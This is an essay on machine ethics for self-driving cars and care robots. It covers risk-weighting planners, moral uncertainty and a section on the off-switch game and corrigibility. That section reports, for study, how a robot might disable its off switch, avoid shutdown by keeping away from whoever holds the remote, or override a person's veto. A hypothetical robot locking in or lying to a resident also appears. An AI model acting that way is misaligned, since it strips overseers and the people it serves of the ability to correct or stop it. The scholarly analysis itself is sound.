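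A strict priority rule can't be applied until people are ranked. *Learning to Drive Ethically* (Li and Okhrin, 2025) mentions an earlier planner that ranks road users and reduces the collision risk for each in turn. Under this rule, even the smallest reduction in risk for someone at the top outweighs any increase for those below, which is hard to justify when all of them are people.

Strict priority is easier to defend between kinds of harm. Germany's government-appointed Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) ruled that cars must accept damage to property or animals if this prevents injury to a person. The commission acknowledged that the rule can go wrong, for example if a damaged road tanker spills oil or a large city loses its power grid. It adopted the rule anyway because engineers can build it and it gives the right answer in most cases.

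### A planner that combines the rules

Researchers have worked out these rules in most detail for self-driving cars. A car shifts risk between people even when choosing its position within a lane, since more room for a cyclist means less room for oncoming traffic. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) describes software that calculates and weighs these shifts. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the work in 2023, and the code is open source.

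At each time step the planner generates many possible paths and estimates the risk that each would impose on every road user. It then picks the path with the lowest cost and starts again at the next step. Risk is the probability of a collision multiplied by the harm it would do. The probabilities come from a neural network that predicts where everyone else is heading. Harm runs from 0 to 1 and depends mainly on Δv, the sudden change in speed that the impact would cause. For road user A in a collision with road user B,

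Δv_A = m_B / (m_A + m_B) × √(v_A² + v_B² − 2·v_A·v_B·cos α)

H_A = 1 / (1 + e^(c₀ − c₁Δv_A − c_area))

Here m and v are the masses and speeds, and α is the collision angle. Geisslinger and colleagues fitted the constants to American crash reports, separately for people enclosed in a vehicle and people who are not. The constant c_area depends on where the impact lands. If a 1,500 kg car travelling at 10 metres a second hits a stationary cyclist who weighs 90 kg with the bicycle, the cyclist's speed changes by about 9.4 metres a second and the car's by about 0.6. The model therefore assigns much greater harm to the cyclist. It deliberately leaves out age, gender and damage to property.

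A person's risk on a given path is the highest value that probability times harm reaches at any moment. The planner combines everybody's risks in one cost:

J_risk = w_B·J_B + w_E·J_E + w_M·J_M − w_B·J_R

- **J_B**, the Bayes principle, is the average risk per road user. For a fixed group of people it ranks paths exactly as the plain sum does.
- **J_E**, the equality principle, is the average difference in risk between two road users.
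- **J_M**, the maximin principle, is the greatest harm that anybody could suffer, however unlikely, raised to a power of at least 1.
- **J_R**, the responsibility principle, is Σ rᵢRᵢ. It discounts the risk Rᵢ of people who helped to cause the danger, for instance by breaking a traffic rule. The discount rᵢ runs from 0 to just under 1.

A fifth principle sets a maximum acceptable risk. The car may take a path above this limit only if it has no valid alternative, so it stays behind a cyclist when overtaking would be too dangerous. The planner normally factors in comfort and progress too, but if no valid path remains, it selects a path based on risk alone. Geisslinger and colleagues don't set the limit or the weights, which they think should come from a social consensus.

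Using the figures for paths A and B as the risks gives a J_B of 0.040 for A and 0.037 for B, and a J_E of 0 for A and 0.063 for B. If these two terms have equal weights and the others make no difference, the total is 0.040 for A and 0.100 for B, so the planner would choose A. It would still choose A if equality had only a tenth of the weight of average risk.

The equality term can also make the planner reject a change that harms nobody. Suppose the car could follow a variant of path A that lowers one passenger's risk to 0.01 and leaves the other two people at 0.04. The average risk falls from 0.04 to 0.03, but the average difference rises from 0 to 0.02. With equal weights, the cost rises from 0.04 to 0.05, so the planner keeps the passenger at the higher risk. Philosophers call this the levelling-down objection to equality. Squaring the risks avoids this problem, because lowering anyone's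 risk always lowers the total.

The responsibility term also seems to contain a mistake. Geisslinger and colleagues intend a reckless person's risk to count for less, but say the planner should never try to increase it without any benefit. However, J_B divides each risk by the number of road users, and J_R as written does not. With three road users and a discount of 0.5, the reckless person's risk is multiplied by 1/3 − 1/2 in the total cost. This factor is negative, so the planner could lower its cost by putting that person in more danger. Dividing J_R by three as well would solve the problem.

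### What the tests show

Geisslinger and colleagues ran the planner in 2,000 simulated scenarios, some recorded from real traffic and some designed to be dangerous. They left out the responsibility principle, because the simulated road users couldn't react to the car, and gave the other principles equal weight. For comparison, they ran a selfish planner, which minimised only the car's own risk, and a standard one, which ignored risk.

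Geisslinger and colleagues looked at the 100 highest risks for each group of road users. The ethical and selfish planners, which both considered risk, lowered these risks for every group compared with the standard planner. The ethical planner exposed the car to about the same risk as the selfish planner did, but exposed other people, especially pedestrians and cyclists, to much less. Pedestrians and cyclists still faced higher risks than the car did, because a collision hurts them more. In the simulated accidents, however, total harm to people outside the car was similar under both planners. The researchers attribute this to inaccuracies in the risk model and to the small number of accidents.

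These tests are good evidence for counting everybody, but they provide little evidence about how to combine the counts, because the selfish and ethical planners differ both in whose risk they consider and in how they add it up. A planner that used only the plain sum might have done just as well, but the tests didn't include one.

Kirchmair and Paulo (2023) responded in the same journal with *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms*. According to Tolksdorf and colleagues' summary, they objected that some of the principles have been taken out of context and can directly oppose each other. The Bayes term does favour path B while the equality term favours path A, but a weighted sum is meant to settle such conflicts. It is harder to settle who chooses the weights. According to Hölzer (2025), in *Enter Technico*, Paulo and Kirchmair argue in a later book that the public has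 to decide whom self-driving cars save.

Tolksdorf and colleagues add that the planner considers risk only from the car's point of view. Another driver who has not seen the car, for instance because it is in a blind spot, is in more danger than the car predicts. They also say that the planner ignores differences in the severity of harm to the two parties. This second criticism seems wrong, because the harm formula gives the lighter party the larger change in speed.

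Li and Okhrin reused the Bayes, equality and maximin terms to train a car by reinforcement learning, with a cap on the total ethical cost. They tested it on 75 recorded traffic scenarios that it had not trained on. Under the strictest cap, the average risk to other road users was 0.071 for the car trained on everyone's risk, 0.099 for a selfish version and 0.398 for a version trained without any risk cost. That first car also had the lowest risk to itself. On a narrow road with oncoming traffic, it stayed behind a cyclist, while the version without a risk cost tried to overtake.

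The gap between the ethical and selfish cars is less certain than it looks, because the variation between runs was about as large as the averages. The training method also mattered a great deal, since a fair cost function is of little use if the car fails to learn it. When Li and Okhrin removed the part of the network that remembers earlier moments, the ethical car put other people at more risk than the selfish one did, at all three caps they tried.

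All of this evidence comes from simulation. The Technical University of Munich (TUM, 2023) announced that it would test the Geisslinger planner on the road with its research vehicle EDGAR.

### Two users and one robot

A service robot more often has to decide whose request comes first. *A Self-Negotiation Framework for Ethical Decision-Making during Task Interruptions in Service Robots* (Reichert, Memon and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that makes this decision according to its users' own moral views. The robot is guiding Alice, who is in a hurry and has a small child with her, to a bathroom when Bob, who is elderly, interrupts and asks it to take him to a pharmacy.

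Each user has a profile that ranks, from 1 to 5, how much precedence to give people in various situations. To score a request, the robot adds up the ranks of the conditions that apply to the person making it. It does this once with Alice's ranks and once with Bob's:

| | Alice's request (child, urgency) | Bob's request (elderly) |
|---|---|---|
| Scored with Alice's ranks | 4 + 3 = 7 | 2 |
| Scored with Bob's ranks | 5 + 3 = 8 | 4 |

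The robot then simulates a negotiation between them, revealing one condition at a time. It accepts a request on the other user's behalf if that user's ranks give it a higher score than their own complete request. By Alice's ranks, Bob's offer, "elderly", scores 2 and her complete request scores 7, so the robot rejects the offer for her. If Alice's counter-offer reveals only the child, it scores 5 by Bob's ranks, compared with 4 for his complete request, so the robot accepts for Bob and carries on to the bathroom. If neither side accepts, the robot uses a default such as first come, first served. Certain emergencies override the procedure.

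Reichert and colleagues tested this in simulation with ten invented users. They worked out by hand who should win in each of the 45 pairs, with each user in turn as the one who interrupts, and the robot gave the expected answer in all 90 cases. Decisions took about 1 to 1.6 seconds, even with profiles of 100 rankings. This shows that the software follows its rule quickly and correctly. The test did not examine whether real people would accept the outcomes, and the expected answers came from the same profiles the robot used.

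In these tests it also made no difference who interrupted whom, but it would in some other cases. If Alice's ranks favour Alice and Bob's favour Bob, neither accepts, and under first come, first served, whoever got there first wins.

Reichert and colleagues call the framework utilitarian, but the label doesn't seem to fit well, because the robot never estimates how much Alice or Bob would gain from being served, or how much the other would lose by waiting. It also adds ranks as if they were amounts. With Alice's ranks, an elderly person with a small child and a fear of crowds scores 9, and someone with a health condition scores 5, however serious the condition is. However, the method avoids comparing one person's welfare scale with another's, because every comparison uses a single user's ranks.

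Users can also favour themselves by ranking their own circumstances highly. Each profile applies the same ranks to everybody, which limits this favouritism, but Bob can still give "elderly" a 5. Reichert and colleagues assume that users cooperate and leave strategic behaviour to later work.

### Offsetting victims

The service robot gives precedence by age, disability and health, but the Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving forbids any distinction based on personal features, including age, gender and physical or mental constitution, when a car can't avoid an accident. This rule stops a manufacturer from valuing an old person's life less than a young person's. It might also stop a designer from considering that the same impact does more harm to someone frail. That would be a mistake in a care home, where a robot has to account for a resident's fragile bones to predict what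 a bump would do to her.

The same rule forbids offsetting victims against one another, and it forbids people who create traffic risks from sacrificing people who are not involved. A car therefore must not swerve onto the pavement and kill one pedestrian to save two passengers, even though fewer people would die. The commission also doesn't require passengers to give up their lives for others.

The commission's reasoning draws on a 2006 judgment of Germany's Federal Constitutional Court about a law that allowed the air force to shoot down hijacked airliners. The court held that sacrificing innocent people to save others degrades them to a "mere instrument". But the commission also says that programming a car to keep the number of injuries low may be justifiable. It reconciles the two positions by pointing out that nobody knows in advance who the victims will be. If the programming reduces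 every road user's risk equally, it was beforehand in the interest of everyone, including those it later harms. The commission compares this to compulsory vaccination, which harms a few people whom nobody could have identified in advance.

The argument supports path B only if each of the three people is equally likely to be the cyclist. A policy of choosing B would then give everyone an average risk of 0.037, against 0.040 for A, and all three would have reason to prefer it. Harsanyi's impartial observer would choose the same way. But people don't end up in these roles at random. Someone who cycles everywhere and never rides in a car faces a risk of 0.10 every time, so the policy is worse for that person.

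The commission could not agree about cases where several people are already in immediate danger and the only question is how many to save. It thought that choosing the course with the fewest deaths was reasonable, but asked for further study.

### The separateness of persons

The ban on offsetting rests on an objection that Rawls made to utilitarianism in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). A person can sensibly accept pain at the dentist today to avoid worse pain next month, because the same person bears the pain and gets the benefit. Rawls argued that utilitarianism extends this reasoning to a whole society, as if all its members were one person, and so fails to give due weight to the fact that they are separate people. On path B, the cyclist bears an extra risk of 0.06 while two other people get the benefit.

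Utilitarians reply that they can add up welfare without imagining one big person. They add because everyone's welfare matters equally, so two people each losing something matters more than one person losing the same amount. They can also point out that path A raises each passenger's risk by 0.035 to protect the cyclist, and the passengers are separate persons too. This is a fair answer, because squaring and the worst-off rule also allow losses to some people for the sake of others. The separateness of persons alone therefore can't show that the car should choose A.

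A critic can go further and refuse to add at all, instead comparing people's claims one pair at a time, as the philosopher Thomas Nagel suggested. The cyclist's complaint against path B is 0.06, and each passenger's complaint against path A is 0.035. The car should choose the path against which the strongest single complaint is weakest, which is path A. With three people, that choice looks reasonable.

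Comparing complaints in pairs looks much less reasonable as the numbers grow. Suppose the choice affected a thousand passengers on a train instead of two in a car, with the same risks for each person. Path A would cause about 35 more injuries among the passengers than path B and spare the cyclist a risk of 0.06. The cyclist would still have the strongest single complaint, so a robot that compared complaints in pairs would still choose A. Anyone who thinks it should choose B accepts at least some adding across people, even if they would also put absolute limits on what the robot may do to the cyclist.

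## Choosing under risk, and when to ask a person first

A care robot's decisions usually affect one person rather than forcing a choice between people, but they are difficult because the robot doesn't know what will happen. Suppose it is walking behind Tom when he sways. Grabbing him would startle him and might bruise his arm, which scores 2 on some scale of harm. A fall could break his hip, which scores 50. The robot can't tell whether Tom will fall, but it can estimate the probability.

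### When to grab

At a 10% chance of a fall, the expected harm of leaving Tom alone is 0.1 × 50 = 5. The harm of a grab is only 2, so the robot should grab him. At a 2% chance, the expected harm of leaving him alone is 1, so the robot should not grab him. If a grab always prevents the fall, the two options have equal expected harm when the chance of a fall is 2/50, or 4%.

Most of the grabs made under this rule will be unnecessary. When the chance of a fall is 10%, nine in ten of the people grabbed would not have fallen. Grabbing is still the better choice under the rule, because ten grabs do 20 units of harm in total and the one fall they prevent would do 50.

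The rule also needs a well-calibrated sensor, meaning that when the sensor gives a 10% chance of a fall, people would fall one time in ten. Suppose it gives 10% when the true chance is 2%. In 1,000 such cases, the robot grabs people 1,000 times, causing a total harm of 2,000 to prevent 20 falls that would have caused a harm of 1,000. It uses force 980 times on people who would have been fine, but counts every grab as correct because it calculates with the 10% figure.

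The opposite error does even more harm here. If the sensor reports 2% when the true figure is 10%, 100 people fall, for a total harm of 5,000, when grabbing everyone would have caused a harm of 2,000. A designer who distrusts the sensor has some reason to prefer false alarms, but only because a fall counts as 25 times worse than a grab. For a resident whose skin tears easily, a grab might count as 6. The break-even point then rises to 12%, so the robot should not grab her at 10%.

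Calibration is hard to check once the robot is in use, because when it grabs someone, nobody finds out whether that person would have fallen. Designers need other evidence, such as recordings of people walking without a robot nearby.

Small risks also add up. In the example from Rachman and colleagues, most of the 100 mistakes in a day of 10,000 movements might be spilled tea. But if one movement in a million seriously injured somebody, a single robot would cause between three and four serious injuries a year. An expected-value calculation includes these injuries as long as nobody rounds one in a million down to zero.

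### Risk in the safety standards

Robot safety engineers already use a modified form of this reasoning. The general standard for machinery, ISO 12100, published in Britain as BSI's *Safety of machinery* (2010), treats risk as a combination of how likely a harm is and how severe it would be. ISO's *Robots and robotic devices* (2014), known as ISO 13482, applies the same approach to personal care robots outside medicine, such as machines that fetch things or help people walk.

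An assessor can combine the likelihood and severity of harm without multiplying them, by sorting hazards into bands such as "rare but serious". This avoids having to put a number on a broken hip. The manufacturer also works through the remedies in a set order, first trying to design the hazard out, then adding guards and other protective measures, and finally warning users about whatever remains. An expected-value calculation has no such order, so it would allow a warning label to replace a guard if the label prevented as much harm for less money.

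ISO 13482 departs most from pure expected value by limiting the risk that can remain. Once the manufacturer has taken all these measures, the standard requires proof that the remaining risk is down to an acceptable level. Under pure expected value, a large enough benefit could justify any risk. However, the acceptable level also depends on the robot's application and intended use, so benefits probably still have some influence. People may accept more risk from a robot that lets them walk again than from one that delivers mail.

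ISO 13482 tells manufacturers to consider hazards from the robot's own wrong decisions, and to allow for differences in users' physical condition. A fall sensor that reports a 10% chance of a fall when the true chance is 2% is a hazard of this kind. According to BSI, a companion report, ISO/TR 23482-1, includes methods for testing how reliable a robot's autonomous decisions are.

Both standards are under revision. The second edition of ISO 13482, *Robotics*, was a final draft awaiting approval in mid-2026, and extends the standard to service robots in commercial use. The new ISO 12100 is at an earlier stage, and the public enquiry on the draft ends on 14 September 2026, according to the listing by the German standards body DIN, *Safety of machinery* (2026). Until ISO publishes the new versions, the 2014 edition of ISO 13482 and the 2010 edition of ISO 12100 apply. Sárosi's review found that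 key safety standards are lagging behind the technology.

### Caution and ceilings

Safety engineers' caution can conflict with expected value, and there is more than one way to be cautious. Suppose the robot is helping Tom across a wet bathroom floor. It can walk beside him, hold his arm, which he finds annoying, or carry him, which he hates. With invented figures, and a fall still costing 50, the options look like this:

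| Robot's act | Certain cost | Chance of a fall | Expected cost | Expected squared cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walk beside him | 0 | 6% | 3.0 | 150 |
| Hold his arm | 3 | 1% | 3.5 | 37 |
| Carry him | 7 | 0.1% | 7.05 | 52 |

A robot that considers only expected value would walk beside him. A risk-averse robot gives extra weight to the worst outcomes, for instance by squaring the size of each possible harm before averaging, and would hold his arm. If the chance of a fall may not exceed 0.5%, the robot has to carry him.

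Supporters of pure expected value can point out that over 1,000 crossings, the total badness is about 3,000 if the robot walks beside Tom, 3,500 if it holds his arm and 7,050 if it carries him. They can also say that if a fall is worse than 50, the designer should raise that number. At 100, the expected badness per crossing is 6, 4 and 7.1, so the robot holds his arm without any special rule. On this view, adding risk aversion counts the badness of a fall twice.

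That argument is good when the robot makes the same choice many times and the designer trusts the numbers, but weaker when the 50 is a guess. People also differ in how they feel about gambles, even when they agree about the outcomes. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) cites Lara Buchak's argument that theories which allow extra weight on the worst case describe many people's preferences better than expected utility does. If Tom alone bears the risk, his attitude to it seems the right one to use, and he may well be more willing to take risks than the manufacturer.

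With a ceiling, nobody has to decide exactly how bad a fall is compared with being carried, but the designer has to say what period the ceiling covers. If each crossing carries a 0.5% risk and Tom makes six a day, his chance of falling at least once in a month is about 59%. The designer also has to decide whether falls that the robot merely fails to prevent count toward the ceiling. If they don't, the robot can satisfy it by letting Tom cross alone. Unlike an absolute constraint, a ceiling permits an act whenever the harm is unlikely enough.

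### Uncertainty about which theory is right

Besides the robot's uncertainty about what will happen, its designers may be unsure about what matters. In *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), the philosophers William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord propose treating moral uncertainty much like uncertainty about facts. When moral theories are comparable, one multiplies each theory's score for an act by one's credence, or degree of belief, in that theory and adds up the results.

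Suppose Tom has a 10% chance of falling. Under utilitarianism, grabbing him is better than leaving him alone by 5 − 2 = 3. Under a rival theory, seizing people who haven't agreed to it is wrong, and leaving him alone is better by 6. If the designers give utilitarianism a credence of 0.7 and its rival 0.3, the weighted total favours grabbing him by 0.7 × 3 − 0.3 × 6 = 0.3.

The problem is the 6, because doubling all the rival theory's numbers would leave its ranking of acts and gambles unchanged but put grabbing behind by 1.5. The same problem arose with Ruth's television and Tom's video call. It is worse here because Ruth and Tom have similar bodies and brains, while a theory about welfare and a theory about consent may have no common unit.

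Ecoffet and Lehman (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, looked for ways round this. They wanted each theory to have influence in proportion to its credence, whatever the scale of its numbers, and they trained simulated agents in small grid worlds modelled on the trolley problem. In one of these, a runaway trolley is heading for X people. The agent can push a large man in front of it, divert it toward two other people, or do nothing. Ecoffet and Lehman gave the theories these scores:

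| | Push | Divert | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian theory | −1 | −2 | −X |
| Duty-based theory | −4 | −1 | 0 |

The first method, Nash voting, gives each theory the same number of votes to cast for or against the available acts, then scales the votes by credence. It almost never produced the obvious compromise of diverting the trolley, because each theory's voter learned to put all its votes on its favourite act. The theory with the higher credence therefore entirely determined the outcome. In a simpler trolley problem with only one decision, the number of people on the track did not affect the result.

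The second method, variance voting, rescales each theory's scores so that they have the same spread, then adds them up, weighted by credence. In a case with ten people on the track, equal credences and no other decisions to make, pushing scores −0.27, doing nothing −0.21 and diverting 0.49, so the agent diverts the trolley.

But adding an option that every theory rejects can change the result of variance voting. Ecoffet and Lehman added a "doomsday" act to the simpler problem, where diverting the trolley harms one person. The utilitarian theory scores doomsday at −300, and the other theory scores it at −10. Suppose again that ten people are on the track, this is the only decision, and the agent has a credence of 0.6 in the utilitarian theory. The agent diverts the trolley if doomsday is not an option, but does nothing if it is. The −300 spreads the utilitarian scores so widely that the difference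 between one victim and ten has almost no effect on the vote.

This is a practical worry, because a robot that simulates many possible acts will generate some dreadful ones. Considering whether to drop Tom could change whether the robot holds his arm. Ecoffet and Lehman point out that deleting such an option is easy in this example, but that it isn't obvious how to do it in general. Nash voting was immune to the doomsday problem, but a theorem by the economist Kenneth Arrow rules out a perfect method. Any non-random voting rule that always follows unanimous preferences and ignores irrelevant options must let a single voter dictate the result.

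Ecoffet and Lehman suggest that the designer could set the credences, perhaps after surveying the people affected. Their agents can take on new credences without retraining, which would be useful if opinions changed. But giving every theory the same spread is itself a moral choice, because a theory on which very little is ever at stake gets as much influence as one on which lives are at stake.

### Letting a person veto the act

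A robot that is unsure what somebody wants can also ask. Suppose Ruth's table is covered with old papers and the robot is considering throwing them away. There is a 0.8 chance that she wants them gone, which would make the act worth +10, and a 0.2 chance that she is sorting them for her daughter, which would make it worth −20. Doing nothing is worth 0. Acting without asking is worth

0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−20) = 4

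If the robot proposes the act and Ruth vetoes it whenever it would be bad for her, the −20 becomes 0:

0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8

Asking is therefore worth 4 more than acting. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, prove a general version of this result. In their game a robot can act at once, which includes disabling its off switch. It can also switch itself off, or announce its plan and give the person a chance to switch it off. If U is the value of the act to the person, the gain from waiting for her decision, compared with the better of the other two options, is

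gain = the smaller of P(U > 0) × E[U | U > 0] and P(U < 0) × E[−U | U < 0]

The first quantity is the good the robot would give up by switching itself off, and the second is the harm it would risk by acting. For Ruth's papers they are 8 and 4, so the gain is 4. The gain is never negative, and it is positive whenever the act could be either good or bad, even if the robot is 99% sure that it is good.

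This matters because a robot that is certain of its goal usually has a reason to stop people switching it off, since it can't achieve the goal once it is off. In the off-switch game, the robot leaves the switch alone because it can learn from a veto something about what the person wants, which is its real goal. It would learn nothing about that from a random power cut. If a coin toss decided whether the robot could throw out the papers, waiting for the toss would be worth only 2.

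The result rests on several assumptions:

- the robot aims only at the person's good and is unsure what that is;
- the person knows whether the act would be good for her, and vetoes it only if it wouldn't;
- asking costs nothing;
- the robot's beliefs about what she might want are sound;
- her decision is the robot's only source of information about this.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that the last assumption is an important limitation. If the robot could find out in some other way, it might disable the switch, collect the information and decide for itself. A utilitarian would add that Ruth's veto protects only Ruth. If the papers are blocking a fire exit, the robot can't learn from her answer what is good for Tom.

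### When the person or the programmer makes a mistake

Suppose Ruth mishears the question and gives the wrong answer with probability e. Asking is then worth 0.8 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.2 × e × 20, or 8 − 12e. Asking is better than acting as long as she is wrong less than a third of the time.

The more confident a robot is that an action is good, the less human error it can tolerate before deferring becomes worse than acting alone. In Neth's example, a robot assistant is deciding whether to book a hotel for its owner, and it estimates that the value to her could be anything from −10 to 90, all equally likely. Booking without asking has an expected value of 40. Asking her first and doing what she says has an expected value of 40.5 if she never errs, but this falls below 40 if her answer is misleading more than about 1.2% of the time. Neth also distinguishes deferring to her answer from learning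 from it. At an error rate of 2%, the robot loses nothing by hearing her answer, but it will book the hotel even if she says no.

One could reply that a robot should ignore an answer that is probably a mistake. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), Milli and colleagues showed that when people are not perfectly rational, a robot that acts on what they really want can do better than one that follows their literal instructions. Neth accepts this for a robot that starts with reasonable beliefs. But this seems to give up the appeal of the off-switch result, which was that designers would not have to specify human values exactly. If the robot may overrule people, designers have to specify its initial beliefs about those values well, which is presumably just as hard.

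Neth also finds that a risk-averse agent, which gives special weight to the worst case, sometimes prefers to avoid information because it might be misleading. Making a robot cautious about falls could therefore weaken its reason to ask questions.

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, considers a programmer's mistake in CIRL, the framework behind the off-switch game, in which a robot learns its goal from a person. A risky act is worth 2 or −50 to the person, with equal probability, and a safe act is worth 1. In 10% of cases, a sign error makes the robot score the −50 as +54, and it then takes the risky act whatever anyone tells it. The error and the bad outcome coincide 5% of the time, which lowers the person's average result by 2.5. The other 95% of cases can add at most 1.9, so she loses on average whatever instructions she gives.

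An off switch makes no difference if the robot decides for itself whether to obey it. The faulty robot lacks the right kind of uncertainty, so it doesn't choose to stop. Carey then supposes that programmers hard-code the robot to shut down on command. The person can now ask for the safe act and shut the robot down if it starts on the risky one. This strategy has an expected value of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. The safeguard still fails if the robot can avoid being shut down, for example by keeping away from the nurse who carries the remote control.

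Carey argues that shutdown should depend on one small, verified component rather than on everything the robot believes. This is sound advice for a care home, and it fits existing engineering practice, since ISO 13482 treats stopping the robot as a function of its safety-related control system. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) likewise makes deference a value in its own right. It also proves that responsiveness to human control and benefit to people are logically independent, so a robot that always stops on command may still do more harm than good.

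### What the robot knows and the person doesn't

Ruth may also give a bad answer because she lacks a fact that the robot has. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, give the example of an assistant that can run some code to delete files. Only the user knows which version of the operating system she has, and only the assistant knows which version the code is for. Each of the four combinations is equally likely:

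| User's system | Code for the old version | Code for the new version |
|---|---|---|
| Old version | +3 | −5 |
| New version | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user does best by approving when she has the new version and refusing otherwise, which gives an average payoff of 1. If the assistant instead runs old-version code without asking and asks only about new-version code, the average payoff is 1.75. So the assistant is right to bypass the user sometimes, even though both want the same thing and the user is perfectly rational.

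A better solution is to tell her which code it has. She can then approve exactly the two good combinations, for an average of 2. Garber and colleagues prove that an assistant which can communicate everything it has observed can always leave the decision to the person. But giving the person more information, or allowing limited communication, can make it best for the assistant to defer less. A care robot that asks Tom whether he wants help standing up should therefore mention that the brake on his wheelchair is off.

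### When asking costs too much

Asking takes time and attention. If that loss is c, asking about Ruth's papers is worth 8 − c, so the robot should ask only if c is less than 4. When the robot is 99% sure that she wants them gone, acting without asking is worth 9.7 and asking is worth 9.9 − c, so it should ask only if c is less than 0.2.

A robot that makes 10,000 movements a day can't ask a person about each one, because at five seconds a question, that would take nearly 14 hours. *The Oversight Game* (2025) treats human attention as a limited resource and studies when a machine should call on it. One rough answer is to ask when asking would help most, which tends to be when the robot is unsure and the harm would be serious.

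Designers can also reduce the need to ask by making the robot's actions reversible. If the robot puts Ruth's papers in a box instead of throwing them away, the harm from a wrong guess might be 2 instead of 20. If the tidy table is still worth 10, acting has an expected value of 7.6, and asking adds only 0.4.

Asking first doesn't help when Tom is already swaying, because he may fall before he can answer. Asking then amounts to deciding not to grab him. In such an emergency the robot has to rely on its own estimate, despite the problems with calibrating it.

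The person may also be unable to judge. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible to offer the child a big red off switch. They note that this reasoning does not apply to an adult with a physical disability. Many care-home residents are in between, and someone with dementia may be able to decide about lunch but not about medicine. The robot could ask a nurse or a relative instead, but they know less about what the resident wants.

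For predictable emergencies, the staff can ask beforehand. A nurse could ask Tom how likely a fall would have to be before he wanted the robot to grab him. If he would accept a grab only when a fall was at least 20% likely, then for him a grab is a fifth as bad as a fall, which makes it 10 on the robot's scale instead of the designer's guess of 2. The new figure reflects Tom's own judgement, at least if he understands what a 20% chance means. He may feel differently about being grabbed after his first bad fall, so somebody will need to ask him again.

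## Limits on what a robot may do to one person to help others

Tom can agree in advance to being grabbed, because he would both get the bruise and avoid the fall. Agreement is harder to get when one person bears the harm and others get the benefit. Suppose Ruth wanders at night, and the staff spend so long looking for her that five other residents get their medicine late. The robot could lock her in her room, or keep her there by falsely telling her that her daughter will visit at midnight. If the benefit to the five is greater than the harm to Ruth, a robot that maximises total welfare will lock the door or tell the lie.

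Philosophers usually illustrate this objection with a surgeon who kills one healthy patient and uses the organs to save five others. The blog post *Objections to Consequentialism* (2014) replies that such an act seems reckless, and that people still dislike reckless acts even when a philosopher stipulates that this one is for the best. That is a good reply for the surgeon, whose hospital would soon lose its patients' trust, but it is weaker for Ruth, because locking a door is easy and would probably work. A utilitarian can count her fear, the danger if there is a fire, and the other residents' worry that they will be next. But if the total still favours the lock, utilitarianism implies that the robot should lock her in.

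### Using one person for the sake of others

Robert Nozick gave the best-known alternative in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He argued that people's rights act as "side constraints", which limit what anyone may do to a person, however good the goal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick’s Political Philosophy* illustrates this with a murderer who is about to kill three people and a bystander who can stop him only by killing a fourth person. In Nozick's view, the bystander must not kill that person, even if three killings are worse than one.

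Forbidding a killing that would lead to fewer killings overall can look paradoxical. Nozick answers that the reason not to kill someone is that the victim is a separate person with only one life, rather than that it keeps the number of killings down. That reason holds whatever the murderer does. People can waive their rights, as boxers do when they agree to be hit, so Tom's agreement lifts the constraint on grabbing him.

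Nozick's argument has a gap. Even if people are separate, so that gains to some never make up for a loss to another, this might show only that nobody has to sacrifice himself, not that others wrong him by imposing the sacrifice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Nozick's discussion of this step as suggestive but not compelling.

In *There is no ‘I’ in ‘Robot’*, Grau (2010) asks whether the objections to utilitarianism still hold when the agent is a robot. His main example is the 2004 film *I, Robot*, in which a central computer called VIKI calculates that humanity is about to destroy itself and sends robots to confine people for their own protection. Nothing in the film suggests that VIKI has miscalculated, yet most viewers sympathise with the man trying to stop it.

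One objection to utilitarianism is that it requires people to set aside the attachments and projects that make their lives their own whenever they could do more good elsewhere. The philosopher Bernard Williams imagined a man who can save either his wife or a stranger. If the man first checks whether morality permits him to favour his wife, he has had "one thought too many". Grau thinks this objection is powerful for people but weak for robots, because designers decide whether a robot has any projects to give up. It might even be wrong to build a robot with projects of its own and then make it sacrifice them.

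None of this changes what happens to the person the robot uses. A patient whose organs a robot takes has the same complaint as one whose organs a surgeon takes. Grau therefore concludes that robots should not treat people as a utilitarian would, although robots might treat one another that way if they had feelings but no individual identity. The argument won't persuade a utilitarian who denies that the surgeon wrongs the patient, but it does prevent a designer from answering the objection by pointing out that a robot has nothing to lose.

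A ban on using people leaves many hard choices open. The film's hero hates robots because one of them saved him instead of a drowning girl. It had estimated his chance of survival at 45% and hers at 11%. A robot that counted expected years of life would have tried to save the girl only if she stood to gain about four times as many years as he did. Saving either of them would not have involved using the other, so no side constraint settles the choice.

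### Three ways to build a limit

A designer who wants such a limit can include it in the value function as a penalty, give it strict priority over everything else, or use it to filter the list of acts before the robot scores them.

Suppose a robot can stop a runaway laundry trolley from hitting five people only by knocking over a bystander, and each injury counts as a harm of 1. With no limit on what it may do, the robot knocks the bystander over, because 1 is less than 5. The designer then adds a penalty of 3 for any injury the robot itself inflicts. Knocking the bystander over now counts as 1 + 3 = 4, which is still less than 5, so the robot still does it. With a penalty of k, the robot injures one person whenever that spares more than 1 + k others. If k is 1,000, it won't injure one person to spare 1,001 others, but it will to spare 1,002.

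Some people would welcome this because they think a limit should be overridden when enough is at stake. But many trivial benefits can also add up to outweigh a penalty. If a minute's delay counts as a harm of 0.01, the robot will knock somebody over to save 401 people a minute each.

Under strict priority, the robot picks the act that inflicts the fewest injuries and compares total harm only to break ties. It will never knock the bystander over, however many people that would spare, as long as it can do something that injures nobody. But if the robot ranks acts by the expected number of injuries it inflicts, it will stand still rather than carry a cup of tea down a corridor, because any movement has some tiny chance of hurting someone. Exact ties are rare, so the benefits of an act hardly ever affect its choice.

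A filter removes forbidden acts from the list, and the robot scores whatever is left. The design by Vanderelst and Winfield has room for both approaches, since its evaluator can give each act a number or a simple yes or no. Engineers call the combination of a filter and a score constrained optimisation:

maximise EV(a) over all acts a in A

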